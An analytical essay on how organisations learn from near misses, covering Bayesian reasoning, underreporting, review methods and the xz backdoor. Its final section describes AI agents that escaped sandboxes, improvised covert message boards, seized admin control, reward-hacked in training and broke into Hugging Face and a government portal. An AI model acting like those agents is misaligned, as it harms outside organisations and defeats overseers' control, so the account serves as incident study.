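The managers also chose their two models before the gauge stuck. A model devised afterwards can be made to fit the event perfectly, so its good fit proves nothing. Overlooking a model entirely is a more serious problem, because it has the same effect as giving that model a probability of zero. If the managers had done this with the weak model, no number of near misses could have changed their minds, since any number multiplied by zero is zero.

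Formal risk assessments contain many unintended zeros of this kind. Everett and Dezfuli point out in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2018) that these assessments usually include only known causes of accidents and so systematically underestimate the chance of failure. The known causes may be a small fraction of the total, especially in a new system.

*Learning from Trending, Precursor Analysis, and System Failures* distinguishes a cause of accidents that nobody had recognised from a recognised cause whose likelihood people had underestimated. Bayes' rule works well when the likelihood was underestimated, as the depot example shows. When the cause was unrecognised, somebody has to take the equipment apart and write a new model. NASA developed a procedure for this kind of work on the space shuttle. Maggio, Groen and colleagues, in *Development of NASA's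 Accident Precursor Analysis Process*, describe it as a bridge between risk models, which often rely on historical or generic failure rates, and anomalies, which give information about the failures actually happening in the system.

### More reports can mean more candour

The calculation also assumes that the managers hear about every near miss. Suppose the gauge at the second depot stuck four times in 300 fillings and the switch caught it each time, but technicians closed three of the cases as maintenance jobs. The managers would know of only one near miss and would put the probability of the weak model at 0.5 per cent. If they knew of all four, they would put it at about 95 per cent.

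If managers know that staff report only some near misses, they should treat an absence of reports as weaker evidence of safety. With full reporting, one near miss in 100 fillings raises the probability of the weak model to 20 per cent. If staff report only one near miss in five, a single report in 100 fillings should raise it to about 44 per cent, because some of the other 99 fillings may have had near misses that went unreported.

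A change in the number of reports is harder to interpret. Suppose a depot has 50 near misses one year and staff report 10 of them. The manager then promises not to punish anyone who reports a mistake. The next year there are 40 near misses and staff report 30. Reports have tripled although the depot has become safer. A head office that judged the manager by the number of reports would conclude that the promise had made the depot less safe.

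Reports to ASRS, the confidential aviation reporting system that NASA runs, rose about tenfold over its first two decades, but flying did not become ten times as dangerous. Tamuz found that the number of reports varies with the incentives people think they have. A pilot who reports a near collision to ASRS may be protected from licence suspension, whereas the FAA can use a report to its own near-collision system as grounds for action against him. The two systems could therefore record opposite trends in the same airspace.

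The number of near misses recorded also depends on how they are defined. Air traffic controllers did not report one near miss over La Guardia airport in New York because it did not meet the formal definition of an operational error. In Switzerland, the category of an airborne conflict depends on the type of airspace and the flight rules, not on how dangerous the conflict was, according to the Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Airborne conflicts (Airprox)* (2025).

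Automatic monitoring avoids some of these problems. By 1986 the FAA had computers in its control centres that detected when aircraft came closer together than the rules allowed. Tamuz considers such counts more reliable than voluntary reports but less useful for finding out why something went wrong. An organisation therefore needs automatic counts to tell whether danger is rising and voluntary reports to understand what the danger is.

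A few good reports can overturn a belief without a count of uneventful cases. ASRS analysts noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s while following at the prescribed distance. The reports contradicted the assumption behind the rule, that this distance was safe, so investigators didn't need to know how many flights had followed a 757 without trouble before they began. But the information did not reach the right people at the FAA, which did nothing until after several accidents.

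Having no near-miss reports can be a bad sign. A company with 10,000 fillings a year should expect about ten near misses even if the sturdy model is true. If head office hears of none, the most likely explanation is that staff are not reporting them.

### Near-histories and hypothetical histories

*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations learn from rare events. One strategy is to collect more details about each event and consider more interpretations of them. The depot example treats a near miss as one piece of data, but an inquiry could produce dozens, including how much residue was in the switch, how long the switch took to trip and what the controller believed was happening.

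Another strategy is to simulate experience. A near-history is something that almost happened, such as the fire that the fitter prevented. A hypothetical history is something that could have happened under other plausible conditions, such as the same spill with a lorry's engine running nearby. March and his colleagues treated the actual outcome as one of many that the same causes could have produced. If the fitter crosses the yard on one night in 20, a review that considers only what happened leaves out the other 19 nights, when the same spill would have continued.

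These methods can add evidence, because people can check the condition of the switch and the fitter's habits. But people can also use these methods to confirm what they already believe. March and colleagues recognised that a pilot who avoids a collision provides evidence both that the danger is real and that pilots can deal with it. An admiral who trusts his crews can imagine many histories in which they would have coped, and a critic can imagine as many in which they would not. The members of an organisation may then agree on a wrong interpretation. March and colleagues therefore distinguished the reliability of learning, meaning that an interpretation is stable and shared, from its validity, meaning that it is correct.

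The University of York's *Contemplating contingency* recounts a similar complaint from the historian Richard Evans, that people who write imagined pasts tend to introduce chance everywhere or invent whatever utopia or dystopia suits them. It also describes a more disciplined method. Researchers simulated the Battle of Britain many times, drawing each day's losses at random from those recorded on actual days, to see how the number of pilots might have varied. They fixed the rule before seeing the results, so they could not choose the histories they liked. But the method cannot produce a day worse than any that occurred, which is a serious limitation when assessing the worst that could happen.

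People can also test an imagined history against records they have not yet read. *Predicting The Past* (2026) argues that historians and social scientists regularly guess at undocumented events, and explains how they could make and test these guesses more rigorously. At the depot, a reviewer who suspects residue could write down a prediction that the switch had been slowing for months, and then open the test log. A log that showed no slowing would count against the suspicion.

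### Hindsight and false alarms

After an explosion, a stuck gauge looks like an obvious warning. CARR's *Special Issue on Close Calls, Near Misses and Early Warnings* (2010) describes a tendency to blame people in retrospect when they seem to have ignored warnings. This is a form of hindsight bias, in which people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was.

Suppose 30 depots out of 100 have sticking gauges, and one of the 30 explodes. Investigators who study only that depot will find a precursor, but the other 29 had the same precursor and did not explode. Even if sticking gauges had nothing to do with explosions, there would be a 30 per cent chance that a depot that exploded had one. Investigators can get better evidence by establishing how the gauge contributed, as they did at Buncefield, or by comparing many depots with and without the fault.

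Acting on every possible warning would be expensive, and people may stop responding after many false alarms. Public concern can also rise without a clear increase in danger. In Ask the Pilot's *Near-Miss Hysteria?* (2023), an airline pilot answered widespread alarm about American near misses by noting that the frequency of runway incursions had not changed significantly for several years. He was concerned about the shortage of air traffic controllers but did not think a catastrophe was imminent.

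Whether to act depends on costs as well as probabilities. Suppose a night worker at the second depot would cost £40,000 a year and prevent every accident, an accident would cost £1 million, and the depot does 300 fillings a year. The weak model implies 1.5 accidents a year (300 × 0.005) and the sturdy model implies 0.003, so the company should employ the worker whenever the weak model's probability is above about 2.5 per cent. The managers put that probability at 10 per cent before the near miss, so the company should have employed the worker then. It should still do so after one near miss in 100 fillings, although the sturdy model is then four times as likely to be true.

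After one near miss in 300 fillings, the expected cost of accidents is only about £11,000 a year, so the managers can reasonably leave the tank unattended. They would be justified in not revising the strategic assumption, provided they had looked for unreported failures and would have changed the decision if they had found three more. NASA's reviewers also had a long record of safe returns, but without a model of foam damage they could not have known how strongly that record supported their conclusion.

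### The xz Utils backdoor

A 2024 near miss in software is a harder case, because nobody can count the demands. xz Utils is a free set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. On 29 March, Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, warned a public security mailing list that somebody had hidden malicious code in the two latest versions of the tools. The code interfered with ssh, the program administrators use to log in to computers remotely, and Freund thought it probably let an attacker get in or run commands.

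Andres Freund, a software engineer who wrote that he was not a security researcher, had noticed over several weeks that ssh logins were using a lot of processing power and that a tool for finding memory errors was reporting problems. A failed login that had taken 0.299 seconds took 0.807 seconds with the new version of xz installed. He traced the delay and at first suspected Debian, the Linux distribution he was using, but then found that the malicious code came from the xz project.

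The attacker had hidden most of the code in files that looked like test data, and the script that activated it was in the packaged releases but not in the public source code. The code also checked for some of the tools an investigator would use. When the first version caused errors, the person responsible discussed "fixes" on various mailing lists and adjusted the code in the second version. People had seen a precursor in these errors, but the likely attacker had helped to explain them away.

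The backdoor's failure can be read as a sign of resilience. Freund could examine the program because its code was open, another engineer isolated the malicious part, and a third wrote a script to detect vulnerable systems. Few computers had the compromised versions. Linux Compatible reported that most of the affected distributions were very new or "rolling" ones, which receive new software continuously.

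The evidence on prevention better supports reading the near miss as a sign of vulnerability. Distributors had accepted the releases because they assumed that a trusted project's packages were what they appeared to be. Freund was not part of any planned check on that assumption, and he might have had nothing to investigate if the delay had been half a second shorter. He wrote that it was lucky that few distributions had yet adopted the new versions. His discovery is good evidence that skilled people could respond quickly once they knew about the backdoor, but it gives little reason to expect that they would notice the next one.

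Bayes' rule cannot give a reliable figure here because a successful backdoor may stay hidden. A quiet year is evidence that a depot is safe, since an explosion would be impossible to miss, but a year with no known backdoors is what one would expect whether attackers were absent or undetected. Finding one backdoor does not show what share engineers catch. If they catch nine in ten, one discovery suggests that they missed about 0.1, and if they catch one in ten, it suggests that they missed about nine.

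Some of the engineers who replied to Freund revised their beliefs without such a figure. One asked whether going back to a version from before the malicious releases would be enough. Anthony Liguori (2024) answered, 37 minutes after Freund's message, that he would not trust even the older packages from the project's website, because the attacker evidently had the key used to sign them and could have altered them. The same person had also been involved in recent changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and Ivan Delalande (2024) hoped those changes would get extra scrutiny.

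## Which features of a review change what is learned

The engineers who replied to Freund changed their minds in a public email thread, with no chair, template or list of actions. Most organisations review near misses through a set procedure, and people disagree about how much the procedure matters. Those who design reviews think that better questions and less fear produce better lessons, while those who hold the doctrine view suspect that the result depends on who has power over the reviewers, whatever the procedure.

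Three forms of review are common, and the spill at the solvent depot could go through any of them.

### The after-action review

The US Army developed the after-action review for training. Hospitals, fire services and businesses later copied it. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a research summary for child welfare agencies, sets out the usual order. The leader explains the purpose and the ground rules. The people who took part then discuss what they expected to happen, what actually happened, what went well and why, and what they could improve and how. The leader sums up, and some groups write a report.

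The night shift at the depot would meet the next morning. They had expected the pump to stop when the tank was full, but it kept running. The fitter did well to stop it quickly, and the controller could improve by checking the gauge against how long the pump had been running.

Asking about expectations suits near misses, because expectations are part of the risk model and people rarely state them aloud. But participants usually judge their performance against a plan somebody else made. The Army's *A Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews* (1993) defines the method as "a professional discussion of an event, focused on performance standards". A shift reviewing how well it filled a tank at night has no particular reason to ask whether the company should fill tanks at night, and cannot change the rota if it does ask. AHRQ's *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, American guidance for medical teams,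 includes a discussion of how to change the plan for future cases, but a team can change only the parts it controls.

### Root-cause analysis

In a root-cause analysis, investigators keep asking why an event happened until they reach a cause whose removal should prevent a repeat. A hospital team typically collects records, interviews staff, builds a timeline, asks why each step went wrong, and writes recommendations, naming a person responsible for each.

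Suppose the depot's team finds residue in the backup switch:

1. The solvent spilled because the pump kept running.
2. The pump kept running because the switch did not trip.
3. The switch did not trip because residue had jammed it.
4. Residue had built up because nobody had scheduled any cleaning.

The team could stop there and add cleaning to the schedule. If it asked why the company relied on two devices that touched the same solvent, it would reach the strategic assumption. The method does not specify whether the team should ask this question.

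Some evidence supports Carroll's point that reviewers prefer causes they know how to fix. For *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators from different fields. Many investigations ended at "preventable causes", the level at which a remedy was currently practical. Stopping there is sensible if the aim is to get something repaired, but an assumption that is impractical to change may then never appear in the report as a cause.

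Hibbert and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, examined 227 root cause analyses of very serious events in public hospitals in Victoria, Australia. They graded the 1,137 recommendations on a scale from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which ranks physical changes that work without anybody having to remember them above training and new policies. Only 8 per cent of the recommendations were strong, while 44 per cent were medium and 48 per cent weak, and 72 per cent of the analyses contained no strong recommendation. Kellogg and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, studied 302 analyses at an American academic medical centre. Training was the most common remedy, and several types of event kept happening despite repeated analyses.

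The scale grades the type of remedy, not whether the remedy worked or whether double-loop learning took place. A valve that physically prevents overfilling would count as strong, although it would not change the company's reasoning about independent failures. Putting a worker back beside the tank would probably count as medium at best, although the company might do so because it had given up its central assumption.

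### The blameless postmortem

Software companies use a written review called a postmortem. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes a typical version. A team decides in advance which events require one, such as an outage longer than a set limit or any loss of data. After restoring the service, engineers write down the timeline, the damage, the causes, how they detected and fixed the fault, and what they will do next. Colleagues review the draft, and the company circulates it.

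In a "blameless" review, the reviewers assume that people acted reasonably on what they knew, and ask why an action made sense to the person at the time. John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, explained in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012) that engineers should be able to describe what they did, expected and assumed without fear of punishment. The idea owes much to the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who contrasts an old view, in which human error is the conclusion of an investigation, with a new one, in which it is the starting point (Dekker 2017). Under the new view, if reviewers at the depot found that "the controller failed to notice", they would then ask what his screen showed him.

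Google's model postmortem also has a heading for where the team was lucky, which is especially useful after a near miss. Reviewers would list the fitter there, but not a switch that tripped as designed. Those who fill in this section honestly are less likely to treat a lucky escape as proof of safety.

A postmortem tends to end with tasks for engineers, such as a new alarm or a safer default setting. Reviewers may then treat senior managers' decisions as fixed. Blamelessness does not require this, since reviewers could also ask why head office thought unattended filling made sense. But if people take "blameless" to mean that nobody may criticise a decision, they will spare the strategic assumption from criticism as well as the controller. The case for blamelessness in software rests mainly on practitioners' experience and on research in other fields.

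### What the debriefing studies measured

The evidence for the after-action review is much better than for the other two forms. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined the results of 46 samples. It counted a session as a debrief only if participants worked things out for themselves, discussed a specific event, drew on more than one source of information, and met to improve rather than to judge. The average session lasted about 18 minutes.

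Debriefing improved performance by d = 0.67, where d is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who debriefed scored at about the 75th percentile of those who did not. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli call this a 25 per cent improvement, and Muñoz (2022) repeats the figure. It appears to refer to the 25 points between the 50th and 75th percentiles, because their other percentages match their values of d in the same way. It does not mean that scores rose by a quarter.

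*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) covered 61 studies, with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found a larger effect (d = 0.79) across a wider set of outcomes.

The effect is probably real, but its size is less certain. Three of the samples in the earlier analysis had very large effects, up to 4.71, and the average fell to 0.54 without them. Many studies did not assign people to groups at random. The Australian Catholic University rated the quality of the earlier analysis as modest, partly because its studies varied so much in quality and results. Forty of the 46 samples came from simulations, but the six from real work still showed an effect of 0.56.

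The two analyses agree less about how to run a debrief. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found an effect of 0.75 for sessions with a facilitator and 0.25 for those without, but only two samples lacked a facilitator. Keiser and Arthur found that teams did best when they led their own reviews. They also found that video and other objective records helped, while Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found hardly any difference. Highly structured reviews worked better than looser ones in the military, but not in health care.

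In both analyses, reviews had larger effects when they were matched to the people whose performance was supposed to improve. In the first, team reviews aimed at team performance had an effect of 1.20 when researchers measured the whole team and 0.41 when they measured individuals. Without the extreme samples, the 1.20 drops to 0.55, so the advantage may be small.

These findings do not show that a debrief changes strategic assumptions. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli included only measures of performance, such as simulator scores and expert ratings. According to QIC-WD, Keiser and Arthur also included attitudes, knowledge and processes such as communication, but most of the rigorous studies took place in training, where instructors already know what good performance looks like. At the depot, a debrief could make controllers much better at spotting a stuck gauge. Head office might then feel more confident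 about leaving the tanks unattended, even though no one had tested whether the two devices fail together.

### The accident model and the causes it finds

Investigators' assumptions about how accidents happen limit what they look for. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals and found that all of them used what they call complex linear models, in which an accident results from several failures and weakened barriers that combine along a traceable path. The manuals generally directed investigators to human, technical, organisational and informational factors.

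The researchers argue that the causes an investigation finds reflect the model its investigators started with. Each cause then tends to become a specific problem for somebody to fix. An investigator who thinks of the depot's defences as separate barriers will find a failed gauge and a failed switch, and will recommend repairing both. One who expects barriers to influence each other will look for something the two failures have in common. Both investigators could be honest and careful, but the first would have assumed, as the company did, that barriers fail independently, and so could hardly have found evidence against that belief.

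Even a major accident may not lead people to revise their assumptions about safety. Reiman and Rollenhagen point out that accidents have contradicted theories of safety only until somebody explained the accidents, in hindsight, with an existing theory.

This argument is persuasive, but reading manuals cannot show how much the model matters in practice, because investigators may ignore the manual or notice things it omits. A better test would be to give several teams the same incident but different manuals, then compare their findings. *The context and habits of accident investigation practices*, a survey of 108 Swedish investigators, adds some support. The investigators differed in how far they saw the "human factor" as a dominant cause, but they worked in health care, transport, nuclear power and rescue services, where the real causes may also differ.

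That survey also found that investigators underused data from risk analyses and audits. This is a more practical problem than the choice of model. If the depot's reviewers never read the hazard study, they will not learn that it assumes failures are independent, so they will not see that the spill is evidence against that assumption.

Other omissions have more to do with the workplace. Lundberg, Woltjer and Josefsson (2022) found in *A method to identify investigative blind spots (MIBS)* that even in very safe organisations, investigators can systematically miss issues because of gaps in their methods or pressure of work. HindSight, a magazine for air traffic managers, lists examples: some investigators concentrate on what they understand or know will work, and others face recommendations that would be uncomfortable for the organisation or for their relations with colleagues. A better manual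 would do little about that discomfort, though it could help investigators who concentrate on what they know.

Sweden's nuclear industry had used the same accident investigation method since the 1990s. In 2008 the country's nuclear regulator published Hollnagel and Speziali's *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods*, which surveys the alternatives and sorts methods by the kind of system they suit. Choosing a method to suit the system is a modest improvement, but it at least lets reviewers discuss the accident model.

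### Answering to superiors

People often learn from a close call by thinking "if only I had acted differently". The psychologists Michael Morris and Paul Moore studied whether pilots are less likely to think this way when they have to answer to superiors in an organisation. They analysed experienced pilots' reports of real incidents from a NASA database. They also ran experiments in which they randomly assigned college students to different conditions of accountability, then had them face dangerous incidents in a flight simulator.

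In both kinds of study, self-critical "if only" thoughts were associated with drawing lessons, and people accountable to superiors had fewer of these thoughts and learned less. Each method addresses a weakness in the other. Pilots who answer to an employer may differ from other pilots in many ways, but the experiments avoid this problem through random assignment. The reports came from pilots with careers at stake, unlike the students in the experiments. Those pilots were writing to NASA rather than to an employer, so promising confidentiality for one report may not be enough if its author expects to answer for the incident elsewhere.

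Morris and Moore studied lessons about what the pilot could have done. Such lessons are useful to the pilot but can mislead an organisation. *Counterfactual Thinking About Accidents and the Human Error Fallacy* (Moore, Morris and Sim, 1998) reported three studies of how people imagine undoing an accident. People tend to imagine a person acting differently, and then favour remedies that change employees rather than the technology or the organisation. The depot's controller might wish he had checked the pump's running time. If the managers based their whole response on that wish, they would retrain him and leave the rota unchanged.

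People may still need to answer for a near miss, because executives who never answer for the assumptions they choose have little reason to pay for testing them. Dillon and Tinsley wanted organisations to hold lucky managers to account, and the Air Force reorganised its nuclear forces only after a defence secretary had removed its leaders.

Specifying who is accountable, and for what, resolves part of the conflict. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed many experiments and found that accountability encouraged self-critical thought mainly when people knew, before forming an opinion, that they would have to justify their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they did not know. Being held accountable after committing to a decision tended to make people defend it. Based on these findings, the solvent company should not punish the controller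 for missing the stuck gauge, but could require its managers to explain what evidence they had for unattended filling and what would change their minds. It would need to tell them about this requirement before the next incident.

The debriefing studies cannot show how much fear of punishment matters, because Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's definition of a debrief excluded punitive sessions. The usual compromise is a "just culture", in which staff can report mistakes safely but know which conduct is unacceptable. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), guidelines from a European association of safety specialists, recommends this and acknowledges that responsibility also motivates people to think about the consequences of their actions.

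### The evidence for each condition

Some features of a review have much stronger evidence than others. In the table, "strong" means that many controlled studies agree, "moderate" means at least some experimental or statistical support, and "weak" means support from interviews, documents or individual cases.

| Condition | Evidence that it improves performance, candour or follow-up | Evidence that it changes strategic assumptions |
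|---|---|---|
| An organised, non-punitive debrief | Strong, mostly from training | None from the meta-analyses |
| Staff do not fear their superiors | Moderate | Case studies only |
| Leaders must justify their reasoning | Moderate, from general studies of judgement | Case studies only |
| An accident model that suits the system | Weak | Weak |
| Independent reviewers | Weak | Case studies only |
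| Authority to question strategy | Weak, with some counts of ignored recommendations | Case studies only |
| Limited production pressure | Weak | Case studies only |
| Lasting memory of the event | Moderate | Case studies only |
| Outside attention | Weak | Case studies only |

Independent reviews have had well-known successes. The board that investigated the loss of *Columbia*, for example, examined how NASA made decisions as well as the foam strike. But reviewers who are independent of an organisation's managers can still share its beliefs, as those who examined the Air Force's nuclear mission did. In *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, Cedergren and Petersen (2011) compared national investigation boards and argued that the causes investigators emphasise depend partly on their often unstated assumptions and on somewhat arbitrary rules about when to stop. Independence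 can also make remedies harder to carry out. ESReDA warns that operators and local managers may feel no responsibility for recommendations if outsiders controlled the whole investigation.

Reviewers also need permission to examine strategy, and somebody has to be able to act on what they find. ESReDA describes how investigators leave out causes beyond their mandate or influence. It also cites a study by Cedergren (2013) of recommendations from Sweden's accident investigation board to the railway sector. Almost one in five led to no corrective action, and a main reason was that the recipients thought the action was outside their mandate. Even a good investigation can therefore leave an assumption unchanged when nobody is responsible for it.

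The people who see the danger may have no authority. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Staff had raised concerns on five occasions about the ship sailing with its doors open, and one had suggested a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed. The inquiry concluded that the company might well have prevented the disaster if it had taken the suggestion seriously.

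Production pressure appears in many of ESReDA's cases. At Buncefield, fuel throughput had increased fourfold since the late 1960s. The eight supervisors were under considerable pressure and did not all use the tank alarms in the same way. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the head of the US Chemical Safety Board blamed a combination of cost-cutting, production pressure and failure to invest. Such pressure may also discourage managers from revisiting assumptions that would be expensive to change, but these cases are all accidents, so they cannot show how much difference the pressure makes.

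Organisations also forget what they have learned. ESReDA's list of causes includes retirements, contractors who take their knowledge with them, and changes of plant ownership in which the design records are not passed on. Procedures preserve some lessons, but staff may drop a precaution if they no longer know the reason for it, so ESReDA suggests asking people to explain why a procedure exists. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010), a statistical study of organisations that launch rockets into orbit, found that these organisations learned more from failures than from successes and retained the knowledge from failures longer. If managers record a near miss as a success, they may lose its lesson sooner.

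Outside attention can supply the pressure for change that insiders lack. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland showed how "focusing events" can move a neglected problem up the political agenda and give groups that want change a chance to push for it. These events are sudden, rare and harmful, and the public and policymakers learn of them at almost the same time. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, for example, helped end a long deadlock in Congress over oil pollution law.

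Most near misses cause little visible harm, and the organisation often controls who hears about them. The false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 did become public, and NORAD got a separate test facility soon afterwards. Attention also tends to fade quickly, while ESReDA notes that changes to regulation and law after a major accident generally take years. An organisation may respond by publishing lessons while people are still watching. In a 2009 article, Birkland argued that many "lessons learned" reports are "fantasy documents", which show that somebody has done something but give little evidence that anyone has learned. Their writers often finish them too soon after the event to know whether the proposed changes would work.

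## OpenAI before and after the Hugging Face breach

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on a break-in that its AI models had carried out six weeks earlier. By Birkland's standard, this was early for a list of lessons, because few of the promised changes had been in place long enough to show whether they worked. But OpenAI released an unusually full timeline of the weeks before the break-in, and it has since had another incident and changed several expensive decisions.

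The models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. The models were running as AI agents, meaning they could act through software tools. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials for its systems and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. The agents broke in to look for the test's answers, although nobody had told them to attack another company.

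The breach harmed an outsider, so it was an accident rather than a near miss. The near misses came in the two months before it, when OpenAI's staff noticed three times that agents had got past the company's controls, and nothing serious seemed to follow.

### Three sightings in six weeks

OpenAI ran these tests, and much of its training, in sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to isolate a model from outside systems. Many agents had no permission to use the internet or communicate with each other, but they could fetch software from an internal package service. On 12 May an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed for its task, and left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet.

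At about that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access, but training continued. The decision to continue fits an assumption that these were lapses in particular runs and that the sandboxes still generally kept agents isolated, though Rae and Alexander warn that a belief inferred from an action is only a hypothesis.

On 27 June a security tool detected scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

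The decision to let the run continue is easier to defend than it looks in hindsight. ExploitGym instructs agents to attack software, so responders might expect some scanning even if the sandbox was holding, which made the scanning weak evidence that it had failed. The message board was much stronger evidence, because agents in separate runs should have had no way to communicate if the sandboxes were working. The decision left in place the assumption that the agents' attacks would stay inside the exercise.

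The agents had taken administrator control of the package service the day before and kept it for more than a week. On 4 July their heavy use caused an outage. Responders investigating on 5 July found an unauthorised account and other signs of the takeover. They took the service offline, revoked credentials, blocked the flaw they had found and rebuilt the service. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

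The repair was quick and competent, but the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board. Another team had seen it in use in May, and on-call responders had identified it eight days earlier. The rebuild wiped the board only as a side effect. The leaders treated the incident as a flaw in one piece of software, and still assumed that the sandboxes would contain the agents once engineers had fixed it. Three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July may have seemed to support this assumption. Shortly after midnight on 8 July (UTC), agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

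### What the repair left in place

Unlike a sticking gauge, a model can become better at getting round a control. During the weeks when the original message board and the unintended internet access existed, OpenAI trained the agents that later rebuilt the board. In some training tasks, agents had also earned rewards by cheating or by tampering with the systems around them, which made them more likely to do so again. Replacing the package service did not remove what the model had already learned. That learned behaviour was a common cause that could defeat more than one barrier, like the residue in the solvent depot.

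OpenAI did not at first know about its own part in the breach. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data had been affected. On 19 July a security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, where agents had by then gained administrator control of a cluster of computers. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. OpenAI and Hugging Face shared their findings on 20 July and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report after a review involving outside advisers and a safety committee of its board.

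### The August report and the three questions

OpenAI said organisations should stop assuming that sophisticated cyberattacks "require continuous human direction", and should no longer expect attacks to proceed step by step or at the pace of human attention. This is a real change to a risk model, but OpenAI addressed it to organisations in general, and the advice does not explain why the company tested these agents with so little supervision.

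OpenAI's own rules suggest a more specific assumption, that a model posed less risk if no customer would use it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's policy for models that could cause severe harm. Under that version, a model with "High" capability in a field such as cybersecurity needed adequate safeguards before deployment, and only a model with "Critical" capability also needed them during development. OpenAI listed long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards as research categories, meaning that they did not yet meet its criteria for formal tracking. The model behind most of the July breach was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so it was easy to treat as a lesser risk under these rules.

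In a summary published on the same day as the technical report, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company said it already monitored many training runs and most internal coding by reading the models' written reasoning. These monitors did not run on the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI had also deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. That is a sensible reason to remove safeguards from a test, but removing them makes the sandbox and the people watching it more important.

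The technical inquiry does well on the second question, whether any finding could have counted against the assumption. OpenAI's researchers searched the records of millions of past runs and published findings that reflect badly on the company's training. In one training run that contributed to the prototype, agents increasingly probed the systems around them, and their unauthorised communication became more serious. OpenAI also arranged for two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour.

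OpenAI disclosed less about its staff. It did not explain why the May sighting had not reached the people in charge in July or who had the authority to stop the June test, and left such matters to a continuing review of its processes. In the technical report, it wrote that with the benefit of hindsight some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, which is compatible with everyone having acted reasonably. In the summary, it wrote that they "should have", which concedes a mistake.

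### A rare confluence?

In one passage of the technical report, OpenAI seems to take back part of the lesson by attributing the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It listed three: some of the test's tasks were impossible, the models kept trying to do them for a long time, and messages from other agents drew the models away from their goals.

None of these events was rare by itself. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent, and it trained its frontier models to work in teams. A combination of common events is rare only if they seldom occur together, and these events made each other more likely. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent came from the 198 unsolved ones. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come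 up there as a task that some model had solved (93/198 ÷ 7/700). Agents that could not solve their tasks kept going, and the longer agents reasoned, the more likely they were to join the board.

The May events followed much the same pattern, as agents that lacked a necessary file asked each other for help. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reported in *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* (2026) that OpenAI later acknowledged such messages can undermine the assumption that separate training and test runs are independent. The solvent company had also wrongly assumed that its gauge and switch were independent.

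There is also a reasonable case for OpenAI's wording, because most accidents need several conditions at once and investigators are right to list them. OpenAI found that agents without a permitted way to communicate had improvised one only rarely during training. When it repeated ExploitGym using the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally runs with, it found that these could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Customers were therefore probably at much less risk than Hugging Face was. OpenAI also treated the breach as a sign that others could follow. It called the incident a "warning shot", said that future incidents might not resemble it, and began redesigning its research systems on the assumption that any single part might be compromised.

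Later disclosures make "rare" harder to assess. On 18 June, before the breach, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines had gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* (2026). Australian officials said the agent had not accessed individuals' personal data. OpenAI also notified dozens of other organisations whose systems its agents had affected in unwanted ways.

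A longer list of cases may show only that the company has started looking, as with the depot whose manager promised not to punish reports. Dozens of cases among many millions of runs could still be rare. But if agents make enough attempts, even a small proportion can lead to regular break-ins, and OpenAI had missed the Australian one for almost eight weeks.

### Repairing the sandbox or the training

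In July, shortly before it announced the breach, OpenAI described how another internal model had repeatedly got round its restrictions. The company had taken that model offline while it built new safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic who writes a newsletter on AI, praised both the decision and the company's candour in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026), but warned that it would be dangerous to "patch the marginal issue over and over" without addressing the underlying problem.

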